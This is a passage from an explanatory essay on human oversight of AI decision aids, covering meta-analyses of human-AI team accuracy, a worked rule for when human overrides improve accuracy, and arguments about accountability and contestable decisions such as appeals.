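Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In bird classification, the AI alone was 73% accurate and participants using it reached 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors.

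Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study fit this pattern, since they did worse than the score. Dane County fits less well. Its commissioner outperformed the PSA's recommendations under many weightings of the errors, but seeing the recommendations did not clearly improve the commissioner's decisions.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published results for generative AI from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the comparison. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Removing unusual results reduced the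 0.35 loss to 0.20.

Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results than those in which both did the same task. The MASAI trial used risk scores to divide the work in a similar way, but nobody tested the software alone, so the results cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it.

Reviews of clinical research are less conclusive. Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten relevant studies, in line with the planted-error experiments. But only two of the 45 studies they reviewed took place in real clinics. They also cite two deployments in which clinicians, like the Kentucky judges who often disregarded risk scores, rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgement. Patients' outcomes did not change in either deployment. For language models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language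 model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only two studies of diagnostic accuracy that they could combine. The confidence interval ran from less than a tenth of clinicians' unaided accuracy to more than 30 times as much, which is too wide to be of practical use.

### When overriding a system improves accuracy

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. Its users reject half of the wrong advice, which corrects 50 errors. If they also reject 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, they add 45 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 95. If they reject 10% instead, they add 90 errors, and the total rises to 140.

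Let e be the share of advice that is wrong, w the share of wrong advice that people reject, and v the share of correct advice that they reject. Overriding improves accuracy when

e·w > (1 − e)·v, or w/v > (1 − e)/e.

People must therefore reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, and the necessary margin grows as the system improves.

| Share of advice that is wrong | How many times as often people must reject wrong advice as correct advice | Correct advice they can afford to reject if they reject half of the wrong advice |
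|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 25% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |

An official who signs every recommendation unread rejects nothing, and so leaves the system's accuracy exactly as it was.

People in the used-car experiment rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, a ratio of 1.4. They needed a ratio of 3 to match the AI's accuracy. They were right 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. The averages from Berger and colleagues imply a smaller loss. In every 100 cases, people rejected about 10 wrong recommendations and 14 correct ones, which left them about 3 or 4 percentage points below the AI's 77%.

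The rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that there are only two possible answers. With more than two, a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

Considering advice also takes time. In an example from *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), a person is right 60% of the time unaided, and the aid is right 70% of the time. The person can't tell good advice from bad and accepts half of it. Rejecting the other half leaves so little time that the person is then right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than the 60% achieved without the aid.

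A person who is less accurate than the system can still improve on its decisions by using information it lacks, as the hotline workers sometimes did. An explanation of the system's reasoning is a poor substitute for that information. Mishra and colleagues point out that the explanations and separate verdicts in their study described how the AI had reached its advice but gave people no new evidence about the car.

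People can also help if their errors differ from the system's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested an arrangement in which one person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. This is the majority vote of three described earlier, with software as one of the voters. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. But the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and the published averages imply that the arrangement was no more accurate than the AI alone.

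Another approach is to send people only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of 122 such cases. Because its advice was yes-or-no and mostly wrong, people could improve accuracy even if they rejected correct advice at a slightly higher rate than wrong advice. But under this approach, nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

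### Accountability, unusual cases and the right to contest a decision

An institution may want a person involved in a decision even if that person cannot improve the system's accuracy, so that somebody answers for the decision. A court can question and punish an official or a doctor, but not software. But the same responsibility may encourage bad overrides. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who answer for a decision want to contribute something to it, even when accepting the advice would be more accurate.

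Holding someone accountable is also fair only if they could have acted differently, which the caseworker in the earlier example of fraud accusations could not. An institution can instead hold the manager who bought the software responsible, without requiring a person to approve every case.

Unusual cases, such as Meehl's man with the broken leg, are a stronger reason to let people override a system. The system may have no data on similar cases, or no way to record the fact that matters. But people also see exceptions where there are none, as when the weaker bail judges gave weight to an out-of-state address. An institution could ask anyone who overrides a system to name the fact it lacked, and later check which kinds of fact had justified an override.

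People may also need to take over when the system stops working, and they can do so only if they have kept the skills Bainbridge worried they would lose.

Contestability means that the person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered by someone with the power to change it. An applicant may know, for example, that the office has confused two people with the same name, which no one could tell from the score alone.

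Appeals also give reviewers a more useful selection of cases. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. If half of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and one in ten of the others do, reviewers receive 50 wrong decisions and 90 correct ones. To improve accuracy, they must be more than 1.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, compared with nine times if they reviewed every decision. Human review on appeal can therefore be worthwhile even where having people check every decision in advance would do more harm than good.

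Robodebt showed that this protection depends on people noticing the error and being able to challenge it. It also fails when nobody can reverse the decision.
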